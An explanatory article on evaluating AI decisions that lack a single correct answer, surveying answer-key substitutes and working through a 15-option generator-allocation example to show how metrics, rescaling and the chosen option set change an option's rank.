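# Evaluating AI decisions that have no single correct answer by ranking them against every alternative

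## Decisions with no single correct answer and how they are evaluated

A value-laden decision is one whose best answer depends on how people weigh competing harms or claims, even when they know all the facts. Examples include choosing which of four patients gets the only donated liver, or which district a grid operator cuts off when there is too little electricity. Every option hurts somebody, and two informed people can agree on who would suffer and how badly but still choose differently.

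AI systems, chiefly language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), now advise on decisions with no single correct answer, and it is not obvious how to tell whether they do it well. The usual test scores an AI system against an answer key made up of gold labels, which are answers the test treats as correct. Answer keys suit arithmetic, but researchers have also used them for moral questions. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that 52 of them (75%) compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' answers or experts' opinions.

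An evaluator can judge a decision without an answer key by listing every option the system had, working out the harm each one does to each party, and reporting where the chosen option ranks among them. Whether this is an improvement depends on why there is no answer key and how well the other substitutes for one work.

### Why the key is missing

Some decisions have to be made before anyone knows the facts. A triage nurse, for example, cannot be sure whether a patient's breathlessness will pass or turn into respiratory failure. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) splits this kind of decision into a probability (how likely is it that the patient needs emergency care?) and a utility (how bad is a missed emergency compared with a needless trip to hospital?). It expresses the utility as a cost ratio, r, which means that a missed emergency is r times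 as bad as a needless referral. If the patient needs emergency care with probability p, keeping the patient at home has an expected loss of p × r, and referral has an expected loss of 1 − p. Referral is therefore the better choice whenever p is above 1/(1 + r), which is about 9% at a ratio of 10 and 33% at a ratio of 2. If two doctors both put the probability at 20%, the one using a ratio of 10 will refer the patient and the one using a ratio of 2 will not, though neither has made a mistake about the patient.

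More tests can improve the estimate of p, but they don't help set r. Yamin and colleagues hold that no utility function is universally correct, and that a busy city hospital, a remote clinic and a worried parent may each reasonably want a different trade-off.

Helzner (2026) argues in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that judging decisions by their outcomes confuses good decisions with good luck. An insurance analyst who sets aside a claim with a 2% chance of fraud has decided sensibly, but would be marked wrong if that claim turned out to be fraudulent. Helzner also could not produce a credible answer key for a study of insurance claims by asking experts what they would have chosen, because expert judgment varies and the key would have depended on which experts supplied it.

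Disagreement among raters is a separate problem. When three people call an online comment toxic and two do not, someone may have lost concentration, and adding raters will average out such errors. Or the question itself may be poor. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction lacks the context that would reveal the speaker's intent, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" has no firm definition. Either can produce what *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls rating indeterminacy. The criteria then allow several valid readings, so even a single rater may consider more than one rating correct.

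Clearer instructions help much less when everyone understands the question but no agreed standard ranks the options. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 clinical dilemmas of this sort. Each gives a patient's story and two recommendations, such as an involuntary psychiatric hold or discharge, and the design excludes any case in which one recommendation is better on all the values at stake. Such cases are hard to write, and the physicians who reviewed the 110 drafts rejected 60. Another panel of 25 physicians then answered the remaining 50, and in 24 of them neither recommendation won more than 70% of the votes. Overall agreement was 0.244 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity.

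All 25 doctors read the same vignettes, so their disagreement does not come from some having more information about the case, though part of it may come from different hunches about how a patient would fare. Medical ethics does not settle the disagreement either. Its most familiar framework has four principles, which it deliberately leaves unranked: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

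### Substitutes for the key

The mildest remedy keeps the human raters but changes what counts as agreeing with them. Guerdan and colleagues study "judge" models, which are language models that grade the output of other AI systems for qualities such as toxicity or relevance. Developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with people, and they usually make both the people and the judge give each item exactly one rating. Suppose a hundred people and a judge model all consider "toxic" and "not toxic" equally defensible for some comment. If the people lean towards "not toxic" when forced to choose and the model leans towards "toxic", measured agreement is zero even though they hold the same view.

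The remedy is to collect response sets, in which a rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the standard single-answer method picked judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those response sets would have picked. This result depends partly on modelling. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explains that raters in the existing datasets had given only single answers, so the experiments assumed a range of rates at which a rater would also have accepted the opposite answer. The loss in performance grew as the assumed rate rose, but a sample of 100 items with both single-answer and response-set ratings was enough to undo most of it.

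Response sets are useful for separating defensible answers from indefensible ones, but they don't rank the defensible ones. In the liver case, all four patients might be defensible choices.

When a decision has no single correct answer, it may still be possible to grade the reasoning behind it. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas in which the AI either advises a person or acts on its own. A criterion might require the model to identify a particular stakeholder or justify a particular trade-off in its reasoning. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (a critical fault) to +3 (critically important). A separate language model then checks which criteria the reasoning meets.

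The philosophers' criteria could favor the philosophers' own conclusions. To check for this, the designers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. One group of arguments averaged 0.53 and the other 0.55, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.56). With only 30 cases, the check could have missed a small bias, but it found no sign of a large one. The test does distinguish between models. On average, the reasoning of 14 models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 47.9% of those about explaining how the different considerations relate to one another.

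Snoswell and colleagues make the philosophical case for this shift in attention, starting from John Rawls's point that reasonable people disagree on many moral questions. To build an answer key from people who disagree, an evaluator has to combine their judgments, and different ways of combining them give different keys. The combined view may not even be coherent. Suppose one rater ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

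Snoswell and colleagues would rather have evaluators test whether a model is reasonable in the way we expect people to be. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. Only 10 of the 69 papers in the survey checked whether verdicts fell within acceptable bounds. Another gap seems more serious. Although 27 papers graded the quality of the models' reasoning, none of the 69 investigated whether the model had actually based its verdict on the reasons it stated. A model could settle on an answer first and compose a good argument for it afterwards. Even a careful argument from sincere reasons can end in a choice that is worse for every patient than some alternative that never came up.

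Another group of researchers restores the answer key by first specifying which values the model should apply. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) uses 62 medical triage scenarios, written by cognitive scientists around six attributes of a decision-maker: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care (staying with one's current patient), moral desert (favouring those who behaved well) and utilitarianism. Each answer represents a high or low level of an attribute, so the correct answer depends on whose values the model is asked to apply. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), which reuses the dataset, a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief both need treatment, and the thief's injuries are worse. The model treats the thief first when it has no target, but treats the other patient first when its target is high moral desert.

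Hu and colleagues got their best results from Llama 2, an open model that was small for its time. Without a profile in the prompt, it matched the "high" profiles 49.4% of the time and the "low" ones 50.6%, which is about chance. They then described the wanted profile in the prompt, sampled five answers under that profile and five under its opposite, and counted the answers under the opposite profile as negative votes. The figures rose to 83.0% and 86.4%. Some attributes have very little data (protocol focus has three scenarios), so the averages are more informative than the results for individual attributes.

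*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) later extended the idea by turning two existing datasets into tests of whether a model can follow a profile made of several attributes. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) moved from triage to insurance plans and used three invented customers: one who avoids all risk, one who welcomes it and one in between. Each of the 1,000 test questions had a separate correct answer for each customer. GPT-5 and GPT-4 matched the customers about as well as an older kind of system that reasons from stored cases.

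Yamin and colleagues specified the model's values with a number instead of a personality. In 576 triage cases, they told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, and the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in needless referrals. On a larger set of 1,248 cases, the more capable models generally shifted their decisions in the requested direction, though some shifted less than the prompt specified. All of these tests measure how faithfully a model applies values that someone else has to choose.

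Consistency tests avoid even that, because they compare a system's choices only with one another. Helzner takes expected utility as the standard: an agent has beliefs about what is likely and preferences about what is good, and should pick the option with the highest average payoff given both. No real agent does this perfectly, so Helzner measures how closely the choices follow the standard, with a number α in the formula

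probability of choosing option i = exp(α · uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(α · uⱼ),

where uᵢ is the expected utility of option i and the sum runs over all the options. At α = 0 the agent picks at random. With two options worth 0.6 and 0.5, an α of 10 means that the agent picks the better one 73% of the time, and an α of 50 means over 99%. Helzner tried this on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and bets on urns with partly unknown contents, and varied the randomness setting of each model. In two of the four combinations of model and task the data showed a structured effect on α; in the other two they did not support one. The exercise was a trial of the instrument, and Helzner does not present it as a verdict on either model.

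Simpler evaluations only check whether a model contradicts itself. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) holds the ethical stance fixed and varies the scenario slightly. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that small changes to a scenario were more likely to flip a model's verdict if the model had also given inconsistent verdicts when the same scenario was repeated unchanged. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) includes consistency in a five-part audit of seven models, alongside analytic quality, breadth, depth and decisiveness.

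Inconsistency is good evidence that something is wrong with a system's decisions, but consistency does little to show that they are right. A system that always gave the liver to the richest patient would be consistent. Consistency also doesn't show that a case is easy. Eleven of the 12 models that Chandak and colleagues tested gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the dilemmas, in a set that sharply divided the physicians.

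### Ranking the choice against every alternative

None of these methods accounts for how the affected people would have fared under the other decisions the system could have made. Ranking the decision against all the alternatives does this in five steps.

1. List the options. An option is one thing the system could have decided in the case, and the option set is all the options that count as available.
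2. Compute the harms. The result is a harm table, with one row per option and one column per party, giving the harm that each option does to each party.
3. Normalize. The evaluator rescales each party's harms so that harms in different units, such as hours without power and lost income, can be compared or added.
4. Summarize. A metric puts the rows in order, for instance by the total harm, by the harm to whoever fares worst, or by the most important kind of harm first.
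5. Locate the choice. The evaluator finds the chosen option in that order and reports its position.

One way to report the chosen option's position is a percentile, the share of the other options that it beats, with ties counted as half. An option that beats eight of ten others, ties with one and loses to one has a percentile of 85%. Another is regret, which is how much worse the chosen option scores than the best option in the set. Repeating this over many cases allows a comparison of policies, which are rules for picking an option in each case.

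The procedure has no settled name and no single founding paper. Its parts come from social choice (the theory of combining many people's interests into one decision), welfare economics, decision analysis and machine learning, and people in those fields use different words for them.

Ranking a decision against every alternative produces a score without an answer key, so no panel has to agree on the best option. With an answer key, the second-best option out of fifty scores the same as the worst, whereas ranking distinguishes between them. Ranking also takes account of bad situations. A decision that leaves a hospital district without power for six hours may look terrible, but it ranks first if every other option would have been worse.

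The procedure needs a metric. Suppose one option cuts power to three districts for four hours each, and another cuts it to a single district for ten hours. From the same harm table, the second option does less harm by total hours (10 against 12), while the first does less harm to the worst-off district (4 hours against 10). Without a metric, an evaluator can still discard a dominated option, meaning one for which some alternative is at least as good for every party and better for at least one, but neither of these options dominates the other.

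The choice of metric therefore plays the same role as the cost ratio in triage, and it is just as much a value judgment. Using a metric also assumes that any two options can be ranked. Helzner points out that the philosopher Isaac Levi rejected this assumption, arguing that two acceptable options may be incomparable rather than tied. For that reason, neither Helzner's measure nor any complete ranking can represent Levi's view.

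## A worked example with fifteen options

A storm has cut the power to a town, and an AI system has to divide four portable generators among the hospital, a housing estate and an industrial park. The case is invented, with round numbers so that readers can check every figure by hand.

Real grid operators make similar choices on a larger scale. They commonly restore hospitals, water plants and emergency services first, as Mao, Mehrani and colleagues explain in *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026), and a plan built for efficiency can leave small or isolated communities without power for much longer.

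Donahue and Kleinberg (2019), in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, use a smaller example of the same kind, with three options and two metrics that rank different options first. A committee must divide two generators between two villages before it knows where a storm will hit. In any week, village A has a 40% chance of two houses losing power, and village B has a 70% chance of three. Sending both generators to B helps the most houses (1.4 a week on average, against 1.1 for one each and 0.8 for both to A), but then no house in A ever gets one. With one each, a house that loses power has a 50% chance of getting a generator in A and a 33% chance in B, the smallest gap of the three allocations.

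### The harm table

In the invented case, each option (h, r, i) lists how many generators go to the hospital, residential housing and industry. If the town uses all four generators, there are 15 options. The harm to each party depends only on how many generators it gets.

| Generators received | Hospital: deaths | Housing: people evacuated | Industry: losses ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 50 |
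| 1 | 4 | 900 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 700 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 400 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first generator provides most of the benefit at the hospital and the industrial park. In housing, the first generator keeps only 100 people at home, while the fourth keeps 400.

The simplest way to normalize these harms uses each party's range across the option set:

rescaled harm = (harm − lowest harm) / (highest harm − lowest harm)

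For example, two deaths become 0.2 and 700 evacuations become 0.7. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gives a well-known justification for a similar procedure, which scales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding the utilities together. It derives the rule from weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining people's preferences.

Rescaling also sets an exchange rate between deaths, evacuations and money. Each party's full range now counts as 1, so ten deaths weigh as much as 1,000 evacuations or $50 million, which puts one death at $5 million. That figure follows from the worst and best outcomes that happen to be in the table, not from anyone's decision about how to value a life.

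| Option (h, r, i) | Hospital | Housing | Industry | Summed harm | Worst-group harm | Lexical place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| (3,1,0) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| (3,0,1) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| (2,2,0) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 4 |
| (2,1,1) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 5 |
| (2,0,2) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | **1.4** | 1 | 6 |
| (1,3,0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 7 |
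| (1,2,1) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 | **0.7** | 8 |
| (1,1,2) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 9 |
| (1,0,3) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1 | 10 |
| (0,4,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 11 |
| (0,3,1) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1 | 12 |
| (0,2,2) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1 | 13 |
| (0,1,3) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1 | 14 |
| (0,0,4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 15 |

None of these options is dominated. Every generator helps whoever receives it, and every option assigns all four, so an option that is better for one party must be worse for another.

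### Three metrics, three winners

Summed harm is the total of the three rescaled harms, and (2,0,2) has the lowest, at 1.4. The first generator at the hospital and the first at the industrial park each remove 0.6 of harm. Placing one more at each site removes another 0.4 in total. Every other way of placing the remaining two generators removes 0.3, so five options tie for second at 1.5. Because (2,0,2) gives housing no generators, all 1,000 residents have to leave.

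Worst-group harm is the rescaled harm of whichever party fares worst. The best option by this measure is (1,2,1), which scores 0.7, the rescaled harm for housing. Any option that leaves a party without a generator scores 1, because that party suffers its maximum harm. Only three of the 15 options give every party at least one generator. Under (1,2,1), there are four deaths at the hospital, twice as many as under (2,0,2).

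Lexical ordering compares deaths first, then evacuations to break ties, then money. It ranks (4,0,0) first, since nobody dies. Money never breaks a tie here, because any two options that give the same number of generators to the hospital and to housing also give the same number to industry. But (4,0,0) ties for last place with four other options on summed harm. Compared with (2,0,2), it saves two lives and costs industry another $40 million, which after rescaling is a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.8.

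These metrics have rough counterparts in the work of Mao and colleagues. One of their plans minimizes total cost, and another minimizes the worst shortfall in service after giving vulnerable communities extra weight. The usual practice of serving hospitals first is closer to a lexical ordering. In the generator case, no option wins on more than one metric, but metrics do not have to conflict. On a standard test network with 33 connection points and made-up vulnerability scores, some of their plans met two standards of fairness and cost less than the reference plan, which was based only on equal service.

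The percentiles show how far apart the verdicts are. On summed harm, (2,1,1) beats nine of the other 14 options and ties with four. Counting each tie as half a win, its percentile is (9 + 2)/14, or 79%.

| Option | Summed harm | Worst-group harm | Lexical ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0,2) | 100 | 39 | 64 |
| (1,2,1) | 79 | 100 | 50 |
| (4,0,0) | 14 | 39 | 100 |
| (2,1,1) | 79 | 89 | 71 |

If an AI system gave all four generators to the hospital, one evaluator would judge the decision perfect and another would judge it terrible, even though both used the same harm table.

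Under (2,1,1), in the last row, two people die, 900 leave their homes and industry loses $20 million. This option doesn't rank first on any metric, but its lowest percentile is 71, and every other option falls below 71 on at least one. Somebody who can't decide between the metrics might reasonably prefer it. It also has the highest average of the three percentiles, about 80, with (1,2,1) next at 76. But that average is a fourth metric, and anyone who uses it would have to explain why moving up one place in the lexical list is worth the same as moving up one place on summed harm.

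### What the ties conceal

Twelve of the 15 options tie on worst-group harm, each with a percentile of 39. The tie includes (2,0,2), under which two people die, and (0,0,4), under which ten people die and industry loses nothing. Both evacuate the whole estate. Anyone reading only the worst-group column would think the two options were equally good.

Leximin refines the same idea by comparing the worst-off party first, then the second worst-off, and so on. Sorted from worst to best, the harms under (2,0,2) are 1, 0.2 and 0.2. The next best of the tied options, (3,0,1) and (1,0,3), both have harms of 1, 0.4 and 0.1. So (2,0,2) ranks ahead of the other eleven tied options and fourth overall, and its percentile rises from 39 to 79. The option (4,0,0), with harms of 1, 1 and 0, drops into a three-way tie for last place, and its percentile falls from 39 to 7. Both metrics rank (1,2,1) first, so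 an evaluator who looks only at the top-ranked option would not notice any difference between them.

Some options still tie after this. Both (2,1,1) and (1,1,2) have harms of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, so they also tie on summed harm. The second option results in two more deaths and saves industry $10 million. Lexical ordering separates them because it is the only one of these metrics that depends on which party suffers which harm.

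### Dropping options that nobody would choose

Five of the options give the hospital nothing, and ten people die under each. An evaluator might sensibly exclude them as unacceptable. None of them scored best on any metric, so removing them looks harmless.

Removing five options is harmless if the scale stays the same, but the winner changes if the evaluator rescales the harms to fit the ten that remain. Deaths now run from 0 to 4. Evacuations run from 400 to 1,000 because no remaining option gives housing all four generators, and losses run from $5 million to $50 million for a similar reason. The old winner, (2,0,2), now scores 0.5 + 1 + 0.111 = 1.611, so it loses to (3,0,1), which has a lower score of 0.25 + 1 + 0.333 = 1.583.

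The choice switches because each life now counts for more money. Going from (2,0,2) to (3,0,1) saves one life and costs industry $10 million. When ten deaths weighed as much as $50 million, a life counted for $5 million, so the move was not worth making. Now four deaths weigh as much as $45 million, so a life counts for $11.25 million and the move is worth making.

The worst-group winner changes too. The new winner, with a score of 0.833, is (2,1,1), the option that had won nothing before. The lexical winner stays the same because that ordering doesn't use the rescaled numbers.

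*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) studies both ways of setting the scale. One fits each person's scale to the options currently available, and the other fits it to every option possible in the setting, including those currently unavailable. If the five discarded options are possible but unavailable, the first rule favors (3,0,1) and the second favors (2,0,2). Each rule follows from its own set of reasonable-looking axioms, so neither choice is a mistake, but evaluators need to say which rule they used.

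Some deletions, such as removing (2,2,0) alone, change no score because the other options still cover the full range of harm for every party. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, ran a fuller test of how changing the set of options affects rankings, using eight invented suppliers rated on five criteria and a more complicated scoring rule than a plain sum. Edalatpanah removed each supplier in turn, then separately added a ninth that was worse than all the others on every criterion. Four of these nine experiments reversed the order of at least one pair of the original suppliers. Adding the ninth supplier caused three reversals because it stretched the scales.

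The leading supplier stayed ahead of all its remaining rivals in that test, so the generator case is more worrying. Edalatpanah also proves that the problem disappears when the evaluator fixes the ends of each scale in advance. If deaths stay on a scale from 0 to 10 and the other two scales are unchanged, (2,0,2) wins at 1.4 whether or not the five bad options are in the list.

Even if the scales are fixed, someone has to decide where to fix them. Suppose a second engineer expects 25 deaths, rather than ten, at a hospital with no generator, but agrees with every other number. Each death now adds 0.04 to the sum instead of 0.1. The score of (2,0,2) falls to 1.28, but (1,2,1), (1,1,2) and (1,0,3) all fall further, to 1.26. The hospital therefore gets one generator instead of two because the engineer expects more deaths without one, which is surely the opposite of what the engineer intended.

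This is a general property of adding up scores that run from 0 to 1. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) gives a small example with two people and three alternatives. The first person's scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the second person's are 1/3, 1 and 0. The first alternative wins with a total of 4/3, against 1 for the second. If the first person's score for the second alternative rises to 1/2, that alternative wins with 3/2, even though neither person has changed which of the two they prefer.

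Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, tested 20 published methods for ranking options on several criteria, using 27 worked examples chosen by the methods' inventors. In 26 of the examples, the top option stayed on top when the researchers made the losing options worse. But only 14 passed the strictest test, which compares the options two at a time, rebuilds a ranking from the results and checks it against the original. Most of the failures came from methods whose scaling depends on every option present.

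The generator case also fails that test if the evaluator rescales for each pair. With only two options, each party's harm becomes 0 under the option it prefers and 1 under the other, so an option's summed harm is the number of parties that do worse under that option. On this count (3,1,0) beats (2,0,2), because the hospital and housing both do better, although among all 15 options (3,1,0) ties for last and (2,0,2) comes first. Then (2,0,2) beats (1,2,1), and (1,2,1) beats (3,1,0). The comparisons form a cycle, as the majority's preferences can when three raters disagree.

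### Counting options that leave generators idle

So far every option has used all four generators. But the AI system could also have left some in storage. A complete list would include those options too, which raises the total from 15 to 35.

All 20 new options are dominated, because using an idle generator always helps someone and hurts no one. None of them changes the ends of a scale, so the original 15 options keep the same scores, but their percentiles change.

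| Option | Summed harm, 15 → 35 options | Worst-group harm, 15 → 35 options | Lexical ordering, 15 → 35 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0,2) | 100 → 100 | 39 → 44 | 64 → 79 |
| (1,2,1) | 79 → 91 | 100 → 100 | 50 → 68 |
| (4,0,0) | 14 → 53 | 39 → 44 | 100 → 100 |
| (2,1,1) | 79 → 91 | 89 → 94 | 71 → 85 |

On the lexical ordering, (2,1,1) rises from 71 to 85, though nothing about the decision has changed. It used to rank above ten of 14 other options and now ranks above 29 of 34. The only added option ranked above it is (3,0,0), which wastes a generator but results in one fewer death. On summed harm, (4,0,0) rises even more. It tied for last among the sensible allocations but is now slightly above the middle of the list, because the list now includes many wasteful ones.

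Adding options to the list cannot reverse the order of two existing options on any one of these metrics, because their scores don't change. With some other ranking methods, it can. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) describes a method that computes each option's rank from counts of other options. In one of its examples, adding five options changes one option's rank from 1 to 6 while a rival's stays at 2, which reverses their order.

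The larger risk with percentiles comes from comparing scores from different tests. If one evaluator counts idle generators and another doesn't, an AI system that chose (2,1,1) would seem to have better judgment in the first test than in the second. Regret doesn't have this problem here, because on summed harm (2,1,1) is 0.1 worse than the best option and (4,0,0) is 0.6 worse, whether the list has 15 options or 35.

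Donahue and Kleinberg avoid the question by requiring every allocation to use the whole supply, though they acknowledge that a fair allocation might otherwise use less. Their two villages show why they needed the rule. Without it, the committee could leave both generators in storage, and a house without power would have the same zero chance of getting one in either village. By their measure, that allocation would be more equal than giving one generator to each village.

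## Building the set of alternatives

Before measuring any harm, the evaluator has to decide what an option consists of (in the town, a number of generators for each of three sites) and which combinations to leave out. Both decisions affect where the chosen option ranks.

Researchers who study electoral maps have the most practice at building a set of alternatives. American states redraw their electoral districts after the census every ten years, and the party in power can draw them to its own advantage, a practice called gerrymandering. No single map is correct, so researchers have a computer draw thousands of other maps under the same rules and check whether the real one favors a party more than almost all of them do. They call the simulated maps an ensemble. Courts in North Carolina, Ohio and Michigan accepted such evidence in 2019, according to *The Essential Role of Empirical Validation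 in Legislative Redistricting Simulation* (Fifield, Imai and colleagues, 2020).

### What counts as available

States usually require every district to be in one piece, to have nearly the same population as the others and to be reasonably compact. Fifield and colleagues listed every way to divide 70 neighboring Florida precincts (small voting areas) into two districts to see how many maps each rule removes.

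| Rules applied | Maps left |
|---|---|
| Each district in one piece | 44,082,156 |
| Also within 5% of equal population | 3,678,453 |
| Also within 1% of equal population | 717,060 |
| Also in the most compact quarter of all maps | 271,240 |

A map with a 5% imbalance is more balanced than about 92% of the maps in the first row, but it breaks the 1% rule. Absurd options make a choice look good, just as idle generators did in the town.

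If an evaluator leaves out bad options and the system picks one of them, the choice has no rank. For example, the evaluator might exclude every option that gives the hospital nothing, and the AI system might then give the hospital nothing. The evaluator should report that choice as a failure instead of quietly putting the option back, and should do the same if the system picks an excluded dominated option. Reporting whether the choice was lawful and undominated and, if it was, its rank among the other options that were is more informative than combining everything into one number.

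Unlawful options are harder to deal with, because the law sometimes forbids the fairest ones. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) compares policies for approving loans, using a German credit dataset. A lender can apply one cut-off score to all applicants or a separate cut-off to each social group. With separate cut-offs, the lender could look after the worst-off group and still keep about 98% of its maximum utility. It could also make the groups equally well off, but its utility then fell below 75% of the maximum. With a single cut-off, it could not get close to equality without a substantial loss.

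Separate cut-offs may be illegal. A lender with a single cut-off looks worse if the evaluator includes them among the alternatives, but it may be doing as well as it can within the law. The list of lawful alternatives is the right one for judging the lender, though the longer list is useful for judging the law.

### Lotteries and whole policies

The town could also draw lots. Suppose it gives (2,0,2) a 5/9 chance and (0,4,0) a 4/9 chance. Each party's expected rescaled harm is then 5/9, or about 0.56, which is lower than the 0.7 under (1,2,1), the best of the 15 options on worst-group harm. But the expected number of deaths is 5.6, against four under (1,2,1). Whichever option is drawn, somebody suffers the maximum harm, because either the whole estate has to leave or ten people die in the hospital. An evaluator who scores expected harms will therefore rank the lottery above all 15 options,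 while one who scores what actually happens will rank it level with the twelve options that tie for last.

Whether to include lotteries among the alternatives hardly matters when they are ranked by total harm. A lottery's expected total is a weighted average of its options' totals, so it can never be lower than the lowest of them.

Lotteries make more sense for policies that cover thousands of people, because the average result for each group will then be close to the expected result. Gupta and colleagues compare firm cut-offs with policies under which an applicant's chance of approval rises with their score. They prove that randomizing improves the available trade-offs only when those from firm cut-offs leave gaps that averaging can fill. If fairness means equality between groups, these gaps appear when the lender gains much more from a good loan than it loses from a bad one. If fairness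 means the welfare of the worst-off group, the lender's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group.

The experiments mostly fit this. On a dataset from the lender Home Credit, with one policy for everyone, firm cut-offs covered 1% of the ideal range of trade-offs between profit and equality, while randomized cut-offs covered 30%. For the welfare of the worst-off group, both covered 85%. An evaluator who cares about equality therefore has more reason to include randomized cut-offs among the alternatives than one who cares about the worst-off group.

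Ranking whole policies also lets an evaluator see patterns across decisions. In a single storm, (2,0,2) does the least summed harm, but a town that chose it in every storm would evacuate the same estate each time. Only a comparison of policies would show that the town could have rotated evacuations among the estates. But the list of alternatives is much longer. With 15 options in each of ten storms, there are 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion, possible sequences of decisions. Gupta and colleagues avoid such a long list by comparing rules that have only one or two adjustable numbers per group, and they keep just the policies that no other policy dominates.

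### How fast the list grows

A single decision can also have too many options to list. A company choosing 10 people from 25 applicants has 25!/(10! × 15!) = 3,268,760 possible choices. If a simulator takes one minute to work out the harms of each choice, the full table will take more than six years. A government that can adopt or reject each of n measures has 2ⁿ possible packages, so every extra measure doubles the list.

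| Decision | Number of options |
|---|---|
| 4 generators among 3 sites | 15 |
| 20 generators among 10 sites | 10,015,005 |
| 10 people from 25 applicants | 3,268,760 |
| 10 yes-or-no measures | 1,024 |
| 30 yes-or-no measures | 1,073,741,824 |
| Iowa's 99 counties into 4 connected districts | about 10²⁴ |
| 250 Florida precincts into 2 connected districts | about 5 × 10³⁹ |

The last two figures come from Fifield and colleagues, who count every connected map before applying any population rule.

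### Sampling instead of listing

If the evaluator can draw options at random, with each one equally likely, a thousand draws will usually place a middling option within about three percentage points of its true percentile, whether the full list has a million options or 10²⁴. A sample is much worse for finding the best option. If only one option in a million is far better than the chosen one, a sample of 1,000 will miss all such options 99.9% of the time, and the estimate of regret will be too low.

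Drawing ten names from a hat gives every group of ten the same chance of being picked. District maps are harder to sample, because nearly every random map breaks the rules. Fifield and colleagues drew 500 million connected maps of Iowa at random, and only 300 had districts within 1% of equal population.

An algorithm called enumpart made it possible to draw those maps. It goes through the links between neighboring areas one at a time and either keeps or cuts each one. When two partial maps can be completed in exactly the same ways, the algorithm merges them, so it stores one compact diagram instead of a list of maps. For an 8-by-8 checkerboard divided into two connected parts, a list would take more than a terabyte, while the diagram takes 1.5 megabytes. The algorithm then counts how many finished maps each choice leads to. If keeping a link leads to 30 maps and cutting it leads to 10, the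 algorithm keeps it 75% of the time, which gives every map an equal chance of being drawn.

Even the diagram becomes too large for most states. Wisconsin has 6,895 precincts, and in tests on pieces of New Hampshire with only 200, more than 90% of the runs used up 180 gigabytes of memory before finishing.

For large maps, researchers mostly use Markov chain Monte Carlo. They first choose how likely each map should be. The computer then starts from one map, repeatedly proposes a change and decides at random whether to accept it. If the proposed map should be half as likely as the current one, the computer accepts it half the time (with a correction if the change is easier to make in one direction than the other). After enough steps, each map appears in the chain about as often as the researchers specified. Consecutive maps are very similar, so researchers run the chain for a long time and keep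 only an occasional map.

In a 2019 brief to the Supreme Court, Eric Lander called it "straightforward" to generate districting maps that represent all the possible ones. Fifield and colleagues replied that hardly anybody had checked, so they compared the output of two popular kinds of sampler with complete lists of the possible maps. The two were a Markov chain and random-seed-and-grow, which builds districts outward from randomly chosen starting points.

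On the 70-precinct map, the researchers measured how unevenly each plan spread Republican voters between the districts. The Markov chain closely reproduced the true distribution of this measure, but random-seed-and-grow did not, even with a million draws. In case the first map was unusual, they repeated the test on 200 maps of 25 precincts each. Random-seed-and-grow failed on nearly all of them, while the Markov chain did much better but not perfectly. The result was similar for Iowa, where they used the 500 million random maps for comparison.

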